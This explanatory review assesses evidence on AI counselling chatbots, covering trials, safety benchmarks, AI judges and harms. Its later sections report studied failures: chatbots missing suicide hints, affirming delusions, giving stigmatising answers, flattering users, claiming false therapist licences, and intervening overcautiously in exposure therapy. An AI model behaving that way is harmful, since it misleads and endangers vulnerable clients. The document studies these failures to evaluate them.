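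Most of the trials have serious weaknesses. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports that 35 of the 39 trials in Sohn's review had a high risk of bias, and in the generative review 14 of 20 did. Participants know whether they have a chatbot, and they usually rate their own symptoms, so hope and politeness can both improve the scores. Sohn and colleagues also found signs that trials with disappointing results for depression had gone unpublished. Reviews can also introduce errors. Sohn and colleagues' table gives the duration of the Hong Kong trial as five months, but that is how long the whole study ran, and each parent completed the questionnaire after a single contact with the chatbot or a nurse.

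### Which problems, how severe and for how long?

The evidence is strongest for depression, but even there the result can depend on which questionnaire is used. In a trial of Woebot with 192 women who had recently given birth, depression scores improved more than under usual care on the PHQ-9, but not on a scale designed for postnatal depression.

For anxiety, Sohn and colleagues found an average effect of 0.28, while Yuan and colleagues found practically none (0.03). The effect in trials of generative chatbots was 0.14, with an interval that includes zero. Therabot's effect of 0.84 is far above all of these, and another team needs to repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

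Other problems have only one or two trials each. In the longest trial on eating disorder risk, from 2022, Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues gave 700 American women at high risk either a scripted chatbot called Tessa or a place on a waitlist. Six months later, the Tessa group's concerns about weight and shape had fallen further than the waitlist group's, with an effect size of about 0.2. This effect was much smaller than Therabot's at four weeks but lasted much longer. In a South Korean trial of 98 adults, an app called Somzz that delivers CBT for insomnia reduced insomnia by more than one standard deviation but had no significant effect on depression or anxiety.

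People with more symptoms seem to gain more. Sohn and colleagues found larger effects on depression in participants with clinical or milder but noticeable symptoms than in the general public. One reason is that someone who starts at 5 on the PHQ-9, like the average parent in Hong Kong, can't improve by 6 points. But trials often exclude the most severely ill, as the Swedish one did, so we can't assume the pattern holds for them.

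How long the benefit lasts is mostly unknown. Of the ten trials that Yuan and colleagues analysed, two followed people for a month after treatment and two for three months, which was too few to combine their results. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability* rates the certainty of the evidence on long-term effects as low for depression and very low for anxiety. According to SmarterArticles, a 2024 meta-analysis by Zhong and colleagues found no substantial effect on depression or anxiety at three months. None of these trials measured the effects of using a chatbot for years, as many people now may.

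### Where the 16% figure comes from

In a 2025 review in *World Psychiatry*, Yining Hua and colleagues sorted 160 chatbot studies from 2020 to 2024 into three levels, from those testing whether a chatbot works technically, to those testing whether people will use it, to those testing whether symptoms improve. Of the studies of chatbots based on language models, 16% tested whether symptoms improved and 77% were still in early validation. For chatbots of all types, 47% of studies tested whether symptoms improved. Writers on AI and mental health often state that only 16% of language-model chatbots have had rigorous clinical testing. SmarterArticles traced that number from an April 2026 preprint, which opens with it, to Hua's review of studies.

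The figure is therefore a share of published studies, not products. Companies can sell a chatbot without publishing a study of it, so the share of available products that have had such a test is probably lower. The count also ended before the Therabot trial. Some of the gap between 16% and 47% is expected with a new technology, because a laboratory can check a model's replies in weeks, while a clinical trial takes years.

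### Claims that went beyond the trials

The boldest claims about Therabot came from the university that built it. In Dartmouth's press release, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, Jacobson compares the results to those of "gold-standard cognitive therapy" and says Therabot could potentially give people the equivalent of the best treatment available. No one saw a human therapist as part of the trial, so Jacobson had to compare Therabot users with patients in other studies, who may have been more ill or less willing to try something new. The press release also describes participants as diagnosed with a disorder, whereas Psychiatric News says that they reported their own symptoms.

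In the press release, Heinz also warns that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health, but fewer headlines included this warning.

Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) similarly reported that social anxiety in the Swedish study had improved "almost equally" whoever provided the support. This describes the averages fairly, but the piece does not make clear that the trial failed to rule out a meaningful disadvantage for AI, or that a psychologist checked every message.

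Sceptics have also overstated the evidence. Yesil warns health services against paying for language models when simpler chatbots achieve "equivalent clinical trajectories". The results he lists don't establish this, and the Hong Kong pilot didn't establish that a chatbot is as good as a nurse. Both conclusions rest on studies that failed to find a difference, which doesn't show that there is none.

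## What must an evaluation show before a chatbot counsels people?

Before a chatbot counsels people, there should be good evidence that clients do better with it than without it, and that it seldom harms anyone. Trials come closest to providing this, but they are slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on quicker tests. The table lists the main kinds of evidence, starting with the least direct evidence of how clients fare.

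| Evidence | What it can establish | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graded single replies | Whether a model can write an acceptable next message | How the client reacts |
| Graded conversations with simulated users | Whether the chatbot notices danger and follows it up over many turns | Whether real clients behave like the simulated ones |
| Expert review of real transcripts | What the chatbot told actual clients, including mistakes nobody thought to test for | How those clients would have fared otherwise |
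| Randomised trials | Whether clients do better on average than a comparison group | Rare harms, people the trial excluded and later versions of the chatbot |
| Monitoring after release | Rare harms and gradual changes among ordinary users | Usually, whether the chatbot caused them |

A chatbot that passes one of these tests still needs to take the others. A large trial can miss a harm that affects one client in 5,000, and an inexpensive test can expose a dangerous reply before any client sees it.

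### Grading single replies

HealthBench is OpenAI's set of 5,000 invented health conversations, with marking criteria written by physicians. AI companies publish their models' total scores, but these can hide poor performance on mental health. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only the 610 conversations about mental health. Twenty models wrote the next reply in each conversation, and three AI judges from different companies marked the replies.

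A model's score is the points it earns divided by the positive points available, averaged over the conversations. The top five models scored between 0.610 and 0.627, too close to rank. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, scored 0.176. Some judges were stricter than others, but any two agreed on the order of at least 96% of model pairs.

Only 19 of the 610 conversations were mainly about suicide or self-harm, compared with 112 about mental health around pregnancy and birth, so a model could score well overall and still handle a crisis badly. Flathers and colleagues warn against treating the scores as evidence that a model is safe or effective for mental health support.

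Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, compared three other benchmarks that grade single replies. The benchmarks ranked models in much the same order and agreed especially well on empathy, which all three measure. They agreed less on related qualities that they define differently, such as how specific a reply is and how well it reflects the user's concerns.

The scores were less stable. When Sprigler and colleagues replaced AI judge models that companies had retired, the newer models gave identical replies lower marks, especially for empathy and active listening. A chatbot's score can therefore fall from one year to the next even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

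One of the three benchmarks included replies written by people. Every AI judge ranked these last for empathy, behind replies from three language models. Perhaps the models' replies were more empathetic, but AI judges may also favour text that resembles their own. Adding more AI judges wouldn't show which explanation is right, because they could all share that preference.

### Grading whole conversations

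*VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. A language model plays 100 different people, 90 of them at some risk of suicide, in two conversations each. An AI judge then answers up to 35 questions about each conversation, most of them yes-or-no. The questions cover whether the chatbot notices signs of risk, asks about them, directs the user to human help, is supportive and respects the limits of what an AI should do. The chatbot's worst failure in each area determines its rating for that area. The test covers only safety, so a chatbot could get top marks without relieving anyone's depression.

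Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked an earlier version of the test on 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The AI judge gave its worst rating, "high potential for harm", 98 times. In 45 cases the chatbot failed to find out whether the user was suicidal or in danger, and in 50 it did not do enough to direct them to human help. The other three involved something the chatbot should not have written. Two replies gave information about suicide methods, and one diagnosed the user. A failure to ask about risk or direct someone to help is hard to detect in a single reply, because the chatbot might still do so in its next message.

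*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) covers self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse as well as suicide. It compares 33 models, in 125 combinations of model and settings, on the same 200 simulated clients. Scores for handling risk ranged from 52.4 to 96.1 out of 100, with Claude Fable 5 highest. Nearly all the models responded sensibly to a risk they had detected, but they differed widely in how well they explored it, for example by asking how immediate the danger was. The average score for exploring risk was 79.9 and the lowest was 22.1.

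The newer models in K-Bench did well, although such scores depend on simulated clients who may not be realistic. Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated clients' language with 50 real conversations between people and a chatbot and found considerable overlap. But the studies that supplied those conversations had excluded people at risk, so the comparison doesn't show how realistic the simulated clients in crisis were. In the VERA-MH study, clinicians rated the realism of the simulated users' way of communicating at 2.9 out of 5. The users' openness about suicide matched their instructions in only 36.5% of the clinicians' ratings. A test may therefore contain fewer guarded, ambiguous clients than its designers intended.

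The two teams also disagree about whether to make their test material public. Anyone can inspect VERA-MH's code and characters, but a developer could train a chatbot to do well with those particular characters. Vowels and colleagues keep their test conversations private to prevent this, which makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the test.

### How well do AI judges match clinicians?

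| Benchmark study | Agreement between clinicians | Agreement between AI judge and clinicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VERA-MH, 90 conversations | 0.77, corrected for chance | 0.81, corrected for chance |
| K-Bench, 151 conversations | 89.4%, uncorrected | 94.2%, uncorrected |
| HealthBench-Psych | 0.79, corrected for chance, but only on which conversations to include | No comparison |
| CARE-MH | No comparison | No comparison in the main analysis |

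The correction for chance in VERA-MH is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

Pairs of clinicians disagreed in 229 of 1,350 comparisons, or 17%. If they had given the same mix of ratings at random, they would have disagreed about 72% of the time. Their agreement corrected for chance was therefore about 0.77 (1 − 0.17 ÷ 0.72).

K-Bench's percentages look higher partly because they aren't corrected for chance agreement. Two people who each answer "yes" at random 95% of the time will agree on 90.5% of questions on average (0.95² + 0.05²). On the harder question of how severe a client's suicide risk was, K-Bench's clinicians agreed 65.7% of the time, and the judge matched their consensus 77.5% of the time.

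In both studies, the AI judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus more often than the clinicians agreed with one another. A judge no better than a clinician could do this, because a majority is right more often than one person. Suppose each clinician independently answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. Two of them will agree 82% of the time, but a fourth clinician will agree with the majority of three others about 88% of the time. When Bentley and colleagues treated the AI judge as another rater, agreement was 0.76, almost the same as among the clinicians alone.

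The judges' mistakes matter more than their average agreement. VERA-MH detected 77% to 85% of the ratings that the clinicians' consensus put in the most harmful category, depending on the model used as judge. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that an earlier version's judge gave the best rating 88% of the time and never gave the worst, while clinicians gave the best 46% of the time and the worst 7%. Breaking the marking criteria into narrow questions made the ratings more consistent.

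Nobody appears to have shown that chatbots with higher scores on any of these benchmarks get better results for clients. Vowels and colleagues state that they measured how well conversations matched their criteria, not whether anyone sought help or had fewer symptoms. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) describes older measures, such as empathy ratings and overlap with a reference text, as insensitive to the clinical qualities that make a chatbot safe.

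To test the link, researchers could randomly assign clients to chatbots with different benchmark scores and see whether the higher-scoring ones helped more. Each chatbot would provide only one data point, so a study of three chatbots would provide little evidence even with thousands of clients. A study of ten chatbots with 460 clients each, the number calculated earlier for detecting a one-point difference on the PHQ-9, would need 4,600 people. Until someone runs such a study, benchmarks are better for rejecting chatbots than for approving them.

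### Reading real transcripts

Real transcripts avoid unrealistic clients, and reviewers can find behaviour in them that no test designer anticipated, such as Woebot replying in Spanish to a user who had typed one Spanish word. But Arnaout and colleagues found that just over half of the 135 papers they reviewed included no human evaluation, and 29% of the rest used no mental health experts.

Experts also disagree. When two clinicians in the VERA-MH study gave different ratings, the most common combination was "best practice" and "high potential for harm". A review therefore needs several readers and a rule for settling disputes. Even then, the readers see only the text, so they may not know whether a client who stops writing feels better, has given up, or is in hospital.

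A popular chatbot has too many conversations for people to read, so a company might have an AI judge flag the worrying ones. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are dangerous, and the judge catches 80% of those while wrongly flagging 4% of the safe ones. Staff would have to read about 4,080 conversations to find 80 dangerous ones, and would miss the other 20.

### What a trial needs

A randomised trial can show whether a chatbot helped, but only if the two groups differ in little else. A waitlist doesn't meet this condition, because people on it get no attention and know they are not yet in treatment. Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, argue that a comparison program may need to match the chatbot in appearance, interactivity and the time people spend on it. *Balancing promise and concern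 in AI therapy* suggests comparing personal conversations with a chatbot to conversations with the same chatbot about impersonal topics.

A closely matched comparison program can also hide a real benefit. If sympathetic responses are what help and both programs give them, both groups will improve and the trial will show no difference. The right comparison depends on the question. To find out whether a chatbot is better than its usual care, a health service should compare the two. To test a claim that its CBT exercises work, a company should compare its chatbot with an equally pleasant one that lacks the exercises.

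Researchers should publish their main outcome and when they will measure it before recruiting anyone. If they test a useless chatbot on ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is about a 40% chance that it will appear to work on at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

Where possible, an interviewer who doesn't know which group participants are in should rate their symptoms. When two chatbots look alike, researchers can also keep participants from knowing which one they are using, as Campellone and colleagues did when they compared two versions of Woebot.

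The analysis should count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if they drop out. As with rewards based on final scores, ignoring dropouts can make a chatbot look better than it is, especially if more people leave its group than the comparison group. Researchers can't know the missing scores, but they can follow up with people who drop out and report how the result changes under less favourable assumptions about those scores.

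Follow-up should last for months, since many people relapse after treatment and others, like Ruth in the earlier example, feel worse before they feel better. The need for long follow-up is another argument against waitlists, because researchers can't reasonably keep depressed people waiting for a year.

Averages can also hide people who got worse. If 80 clients improve by 5 points and 20 deteriorate by 5, the average improvement is 3 points, which looks better than a comparison group where everyone improves by 2. Researchers should therefore count reliable deteriorations in both groups, ask participants directly about suicide attempts, hospital admissions and dependence on the chatbot, and contact those who stopped using it.

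Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reached similar conclusions in November 2025. They thought waitlists might not be ideal as control groups and wanted independent investigators to run trials over a substantial period, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025).

### How many people does it take to rule out a rare harm?

Suppose a trial gives a chatbot to 106 people, as many as were offered Therabot, and none of them attempts suicide. If the true risk for each person is p, the chance that all n people in a trial avoid the event is

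(1 − p)ⁿ.

The highest risk reasonably compatible with seeing no events is the one that makes this chance 5%. For trials of more than about 30 people, that risk is close to

p = 3 ÷ n,

which statisticians call the rule of three. For 106 people it is 2.8%. Among a million users, a rate of 2.8% would mean 28,000 people harmed, so a clean record in a trial of this size is weak evidence of safety.

To rule out an event rate above 1 in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 people with no events. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 people with no events. If one event occurs among the 3,000, the trial would need about 4,700 people in total, with no further events, to support the same claim.

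*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm and how long they followed people. If researchers wait for participants to report problems, they may record none because nobody asked. The limit also applies only to people like those in the trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, which is about drugs, notes that the rule works for subgroups too. If only 30 of 3,000 participants have a history of psychosis and no harm is recorded among them, the true rate for that group could still be as high as about 10%. If the trial excluded suicidal people, its results provide almost no evidence about their risk.

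Showing that a chatbot causes a rare harm is harder still, because some depressed people attempt suicide whatever treatment they get. A trial would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in attempts from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. Hardly any developers will run a trial that large, so evidence about such harms will have to come mostly from monitoring after release.

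Monitoring covers enough people but usually lacks a comparison group. Voluntary reports from users or relatives also give a poor idea of how common a harm is, since nobody knows how many cases go unreported. A company could do better by contacting a random sample of users at fixed intervals, including those who have stopped using the chatbot. It could also release a new version to a random half of its users first and compare the two halves.

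### When the model changes after its trial

A trial tests one version of a chatbot, and the company may replace it before the results appear. Even small changes can affect scores. In K-Bench, telling a model to act therapeutically raised one weak model's risk score by 17.9 points, but lowered the score in 37 of 61 comparisons across all models. Letting models reason for longer lowered it in 21 of 30 comparisons. Flathers and colleagues found that the latest model in each of three families scored lower on mental health than its predecessor, though the difference was marginal in one family.

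A company could freeze the version it tested. Clients would then get exactly what the trial studied, but they would miss later improvements, including fixes for dangerous replies. Alternatively, under an FDA framework, a company can set out in advance how it will manage future updates.

Speakers at the FDA's November meeting disagreed about whether such plans are enough. The *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that two speakers from MIT wanted companies to give independent researchers direct access to their models to simulate crises and test the models continuously. Diana Zuckerman of the NCHR, a health research organisation, thought it nearly impossible to evaluate systems that change constantly, especially for an understaffed agency. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen wanted regulators to examine the effects of later changes before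 approving a product.

Automatic tests are cheap enough to repeat after every update. Belli and colleagues put the cost of running VERA-MH on one company's model at about $220. A repeat test could show that an update had stopped a chatbot from asking about suicide, but it could not show that the benefits found in a trial had survived. A change of model or therapeutic method would justify a new randomised comparison between the old and new versions, but a purely cosmetic change would not.

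The tests need maintenance as well. Sprigler and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce one benchmark because companies had withdrawn the models that served as its judges. Testers have to keep old replies and re-mark them with each new judge to tell whether the chatbot or the judge has changed.

### Are trials too slow for software people already use?

Developers reasonably object to delay. By the time Kuta and colleagues published their comparison of ChatMind and ChatGPT in 2026, the models they had tested were out of date. At the FDA meeting, the heads of two small health technology companies complained about long regulatory cycles and high costs. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, an app for stress and relationship problems, argued that people are already turning to generative AI because their needs are unmet, and that existing rules are enough for low-risk wellness products.

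The strongest argument for moving faster is that people will use AI for counselling in the meantime. If strict requirements keep a carefully designed chatbot off the market, many of its potential clients will use a general-purpose chatbot that hasn't been trialled for counselling either. Some of them would have been better off with the new product, so a three-year trial leaves them worse off while it runs.

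Abrams and Zuckerman wanted rigorous trials anyway. Zuckerman objected that the line between wellness and treatment is unreliable, because vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. Abrams warned that once the FDA authorises an autonomous product, its maker may use that authorisation as a defence against claims by people the product has harmed.

Much of the delay is avoidable. A company with a million users could recruit 3,000 volunteers if 0.3% of them agreed, and eight weeks of treatment with six months of follow-up takes less than a year. Researchers could also keep one trial running and add new versions as they appear. A company that advertises a treatment for depression should have trial evidence for that claim. People already use general-purpose chatbots for counselling, so a trial can't come before use, but crisis tests before each update and follow-up of a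 random sample of users could start straight away.

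## What goes wrong when AI counsels without supervision?

In the Therabot trial, staff could step in or correct the chatbot. Most people who confide in a chatbot do so without supervision, meaning that no clinician reviews the conversation or can step in. That leaves the client to notice any mistakes.

Researchers have found several kinds of failure, mostly by sending chatbots test messages and judging the replies. They know much less about how often these failures hurt anyone.

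### Missed signs of suicide risk

Suicidal people may only hint at their plans. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, tested how language models respond to such hints. The team, led from Stanford University, summarised ten American and British guidelines and treatment manuals and gave the summary to the models as instructions. It then sent them ten messages, two for each of five problems: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania and obsessive-compulsive behaviour. In some tests, the message came partway through the transcript of a real therapy session.

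GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models replied appropriately less than 80% of the time overall, compared with 93% for 16 human therapists. Five commercial therapy chatbots did so about 50% of the time, but each answered only ten messages, so one reply changes a chatbot's score by ten percentage points.

In one test, GPT-4o received a message that mentioned a personal setback and then asked a factual question that hinted at suicidal intent. The model expressed sympathy and recommended professional help, but then answered the question. Developers train models to answer factual questions, and most people who ask this one have an innocent reason. The danger becomes clear only when the reader connects the question with the setback.

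A chatbot can also recognise distress and respond by withdrawing. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes an 18-month study at Brown University. Seven trained peer counsellors wrote instructions for language models to follow CBT, then had the models counsel them in 110 sessions. Three licensed psychologists reviewed another 27 sessions, in which a model replied to clients' lines from published transcripts. The researchers compared the practitioners' observations with professional codes of conduct and identified 15 kinds of ethical violation in five groups: ignoring the client's circumstances, poor collaboration, deceptive empathy, discrimination and poor handling of crises.

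In one session, a client wrote about feeling lonely and depressed. The chatbot said it couldn't help and suggested talking to a professional or someone the client trusted. One psychologist pointed out that the client had been talking about rejection, and that the chatbot had now rejected them too, without even giving a crisis line number. The study was qualitative, so it can't show how common any violation was. Its models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3 and Llama 3.2, all now old.

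Newer models handle suicide risk better. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports a test on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of them, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause mistakes, so the updated model's 9% failure rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. Newer models also did well in the 2026 K-Bench comparison.

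But chatbots still sometimes withdraw from patients. In the tests for *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that anyone can download, gave an empty or nearly empty reply to 20 of 250 messages from simulated trauma patients.

### Agreement with delusions

The models in the Stanford-led study did worst on delusions, where GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately only about 45% of the time. In one message, a client who believes they are dead wonders why everyone is acting normally. All the models' replies invited the client to say more, but none stated that the client was alive. Noni, a chatbot on the support platform 7 Cups, expressed sympathy for the client's difficult feelings "after passing away".

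Accepting the client's premise is often the most natural way to continue the conversation, and training on user approval can make a chatbot more likely to agree. The agreement then becomes part of the text the model uses to generate its next reply. The client may also take it as independent confirmation, although the chatbot has only repeated what the client wrote.

Chatbots seem to handle subtle delusions worse than obvious ones. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, describe an experiment in which simulated users became increasingly delusional. The chatbots reinforced delusions more readily when users only implied them.

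It isn't always clear what counts as a delusion. In the Brown study, a client said she felt her father wished she had never been born, and the chatbot called this a heavy burden. The psychologists thought it should have challenged the belief. All three had experience of CBT, in which challenging beliefs is standard. A person-centred therapist might well have reflected the feeling back, much as the chatbot did, and the client could also have been right about her father.

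OpenAI reports a large improvement on clearer cases. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems, the updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the test and the standards it trained the model to meet. Clinicians comparing the update with the older GPT-4o found 39% fewer undesirable replies, a smaller improvement.

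Research on whether chatbots cause or worsen psychosis is still largely theoretical. Of the seven papers on the subject in Diel's review, six were conceptual and the seventh was the experiment with simulated users.

### Stigma towards some diagnoses

Moore and colleagues also gave models short descriptions of fictional people with depression, schizophrenia, alcohol dependence or ordinary daily troubles. They asked questions adapted from American surveys, such as whether the model would work closely with the person or expected them to be violent. Each model answered 14 questions about each of 72 descriptions, for a total of 1,008.

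GPT-4o gave stigmatising answers 38% of the time, and the largest Llama 3.1 model did so 75% of the time. No model showed stigma towards people with daily troubles. All but the smallest model showed more stigma towards schizophrenia and alcohol dependence than towards depression, and no model ever expressed willingness to have someone with alcohol dependence marry into the family.

A language model has no family, so this answer probably reflects what people have written about alcoholics. It may not affect how the model talks to an alcoholic. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers can differ from behaviour. To test for stigma in counselling itself, researchers could send a chatbot the same complaint from clients with different diagnoses and compare the replies.

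One peer counsellor in the Brown study noticed something similar with gender. Messages about a female abuser often triggered a warning about the platform's rules, but when the abuser was male, the session continued normally. The platform's filter may have caused this rather than the language model, but either way the warning would make it harder for a client to describe abuse.

### Safeguards in long conversations

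A long conversation gives a chatbot more chances to cause harm. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 100 is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

The risk per reply can also rise as a conversation grows, because the client's messages and the chatbot's earlier replies gradually outweigh the company's standing instructions in the text the model is continuing. A chatbot that has already accepted a hopeless view of the client's life is then more likely to keep accepting it. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* cites a 2026 benchmark in which simulated conversations pressed 27 models for harmful medical answers, and the median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.0.

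However, conversation length alone doesn't explain the problem. In the Stanford-led study, models replied slightly better when the test message followed 50 or more turns of a real therapy session. Those transcripts gave the models a human therapist's replies as a good example to follow, whereas in an ordinary long chat the examples are the chatbot's own earlier replies.

OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 models were more than 95% reliable in long conversations that it selected as likely to cause failures. Many other tests start a new chat each time, but Diel and colleagues point out that real users usually have a history with the chatbot, which can affect its replies.

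### Dependence

A chatbot is available at any hour, doesn't get tired of the client and has no reason to end the session. Someone who feels anxious at night can therefore get reassurance every time, without learning to manage the feeling or telling anyone else about it.

Diel's review includes 36 papers on dependence, but 19 of them measured use and wellbeing only once. If heavy users are lonelier, a single measurement can't show whether the chatbot made them lonely or lonely people use it more. One study that questioned 3,843 adolescents twice supports the second explanation. It found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse.

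Experiments should separate cause from effect better, but their results so far are mixed. In a trial with 981 participants, what the researchers varied had no significant effect, although people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes. Ibrahim's three-week experiment, described earlier, found that a flattering chatbot slightly reduced people's satisfaction with their social lives.

The measures of dependence are also poor. Many questionnaires adapt questions about smartphone or internet addiction, and some don't distinguish between relying on a chatbot for comfort and relying on it for homework. A survey of 1,000 users found mild to moderate dependence in 76%, but that figure probably includes many people who were doing fine.

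Dependence becomes a practical problem when a company closes its product, as Woebot's maker did in 2025. Researchers interviewed 58 users of Soulmate, a companion chatbot, about its shutdown. The users likened the loss to a death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another service. A therapist who retires can prepare clients for the ending and refer them to someone else.

### False credentials and lost privacy

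People can instruct a language model to play almost any character, including a licensed therapist. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a therapist character on Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. The character claimed to be a licensed counsellor trained in CBT and had held 40.1 million conversations. In small print at the bottom of the page, the site told users to treat everything the character wrote as fiction.

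A chatbot's false claim to be a licensed therapist could affect how users judge its advice. A licence implies that someone has checked the therapist's training and that a client can complain to a licensing board. A user who believes the claim may trust bad advice or put off looking for a real therapist.

Practitioners in the Brown study objected to phrases such as "I understand", because a program has no experience with which to understand anyone. But many users find such phrases comforting even though they know they are talking to a program. Banning them would also make it harder for a chatbot to respond warmly in a crisis, and the same practitioners criticised chatbots for being cold.

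False credentials may also encourage people to reveal more than they otherwise would. Whatever they type goes to a company, which may store it or use it to train models. Privacy was the most common concern in the 32 conceptual papers Diel and colleagues reviewed, appearing in 13. HIPAA, the main American medical privacy law, doesn't automatically cover chatbots, even those sold for mental health. Removing names may not keep people anonymous, because other details can still identify them.

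In 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. The order ended after a few months, but it showed that a company may have to keep a conversation even after the user deletes it.

Privacy can also conflict with safety. A company has to analyse what users write to detect that one is suicidal, and alerting a relative reveals something about the conversation. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes safety notifications for parents and plans to let adults name a trusted contact. Such alerts might save someone's life, but they might also discourage a teenager from mentioning suicide.

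### When caution does harm

Some treatments require clients to face distress. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, the client describes a traumatic memory in detail while the therapist asks how distressed they feel. Clients learn that they can bear the memory without escaping from it. If the therapist keeps interrupting to comfort them, they may conclude that they coped only because of the comfort.

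*AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* tested four models on 250 messages from simulated clients in this treatment. In one, a client remembers sitting frozen in a car after a crash, with traffic coming towards them. In the reference answer, a model trained on the treatment only asks the client to rate their distress. Qwen 3.5 told the client that they were safe and guided them through a breathing exercise. Three of the four models used the phrase "you are safe" in 34% to 42% of their replies.

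AI judges found 49 cases in which Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite treated a memory as a present emergency. For example, it advised a client who was remembering a hostage situation to follow the authorities' instructions and leave if possible.

Of the 250 messages, 175 suggested worsening distress but no immediate danger. On these, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.90 out of 1 for therapeutic appropriateness, and the other models scored between 0.48 and 0.62. The paper also reports a collapse at the highest level of risk, but only six messages were at that level, and it gives Sonnet's score for them as 0.72 in one place and 0.33 in another.

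No clinicians graded the replies, and the AI judges often disagreed. GPT-5.4 gave an average of 0.90 for appropriateness and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 0.52, apparently because Opus gave more weight to the treatment. The researchers blame safety training for the failures, but they didn't compare the same model with and without it. The models may instead have been trained on too few examples of exposure therapy.

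A second test weakens the claim that one cause explains everything. The researchers gave the models CBT exercises, 29 of which included an added remark about thoughts of self-harm. Qwen and Gemini, which had done badly in the exposure test, completed the exercises normally. Sonnet, which had done best, also completed nearly all of them but added a safety message in 31% of cases.

The researchers count this message as interference, because they had told the models to mention crisis services only if danger was imminent. But someone who has just mentioned thoughts of self-harm may be in danger, and a counsellor has to ask to find out. VERA-MH, the suicide-risk test described earlier, penalises chatbots that don't ask. A developer who trained a chatbot to do well on one of these tests could make it do worse on the other.

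Human therapists can resolve this conflict because they assess clients before starting exposure and watch them during it. An unsupervised chatbot may lack the information to distinguish a person doing a planned exercise from one reliving a trauma alone. Reassurance is reasonable in the second case. Products meant to guide exercises between sessions, as one of Therabot's developers has suggested, would need information from the therapist about what the client is supposed to be doing.

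### How often does harm occur?

OpenAI has published estimates of how many people show signs of crisis while using ChatGPT. The technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that even small percentages of more than 800 million weekly users are large numbers of people.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
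| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The estimates also depend on software that has to find rare cases. If it wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 users who weren't suicidal, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.15%. But it may also miss people who hide how they feel. OpenAI warns that its estimates could change considerably.

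Even perfect figures wouldn't show how ChatGPT affected these people. Some were in crisis before they opened it. It may have calmed some of them and made others worse, and the 1.2 million would include both groups. OpenAI also estimates that its update reduced undesirable replies by 65% to 80%, but that doesn't measure how the replies affected the people who received them.

Diel and colleagues found the same gap in academic research when they reviewed 119 papers in *npj Digital Medicine* in August 2026. The 32 conceptual papers mention 22 types of risk or harm, from false information and dependence to the sudden shutdown of a service. The review concludes that it is still unclear how often these harms occur and how they affect users. Of the 29 studies of chatbots used for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented or standardised messages, and only two examined real exchanges between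 patients and chatbots.

The review left out papers about benefits, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. It also included preprints and didn't assess the quality of the studies. The list of 22 harms is useful for deciding what to look for, but it doesn't show how many people each harm affects.

### Lawsuits over users' deaths

Families have brought some of the most serious allegations to court. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after long conversations with a character on Character.AI. His mother sued, alleging that the product had caused his death. In 2025 a judge allowed most of her claims to proceed, without ruling on whether they were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial on what had caused his death.

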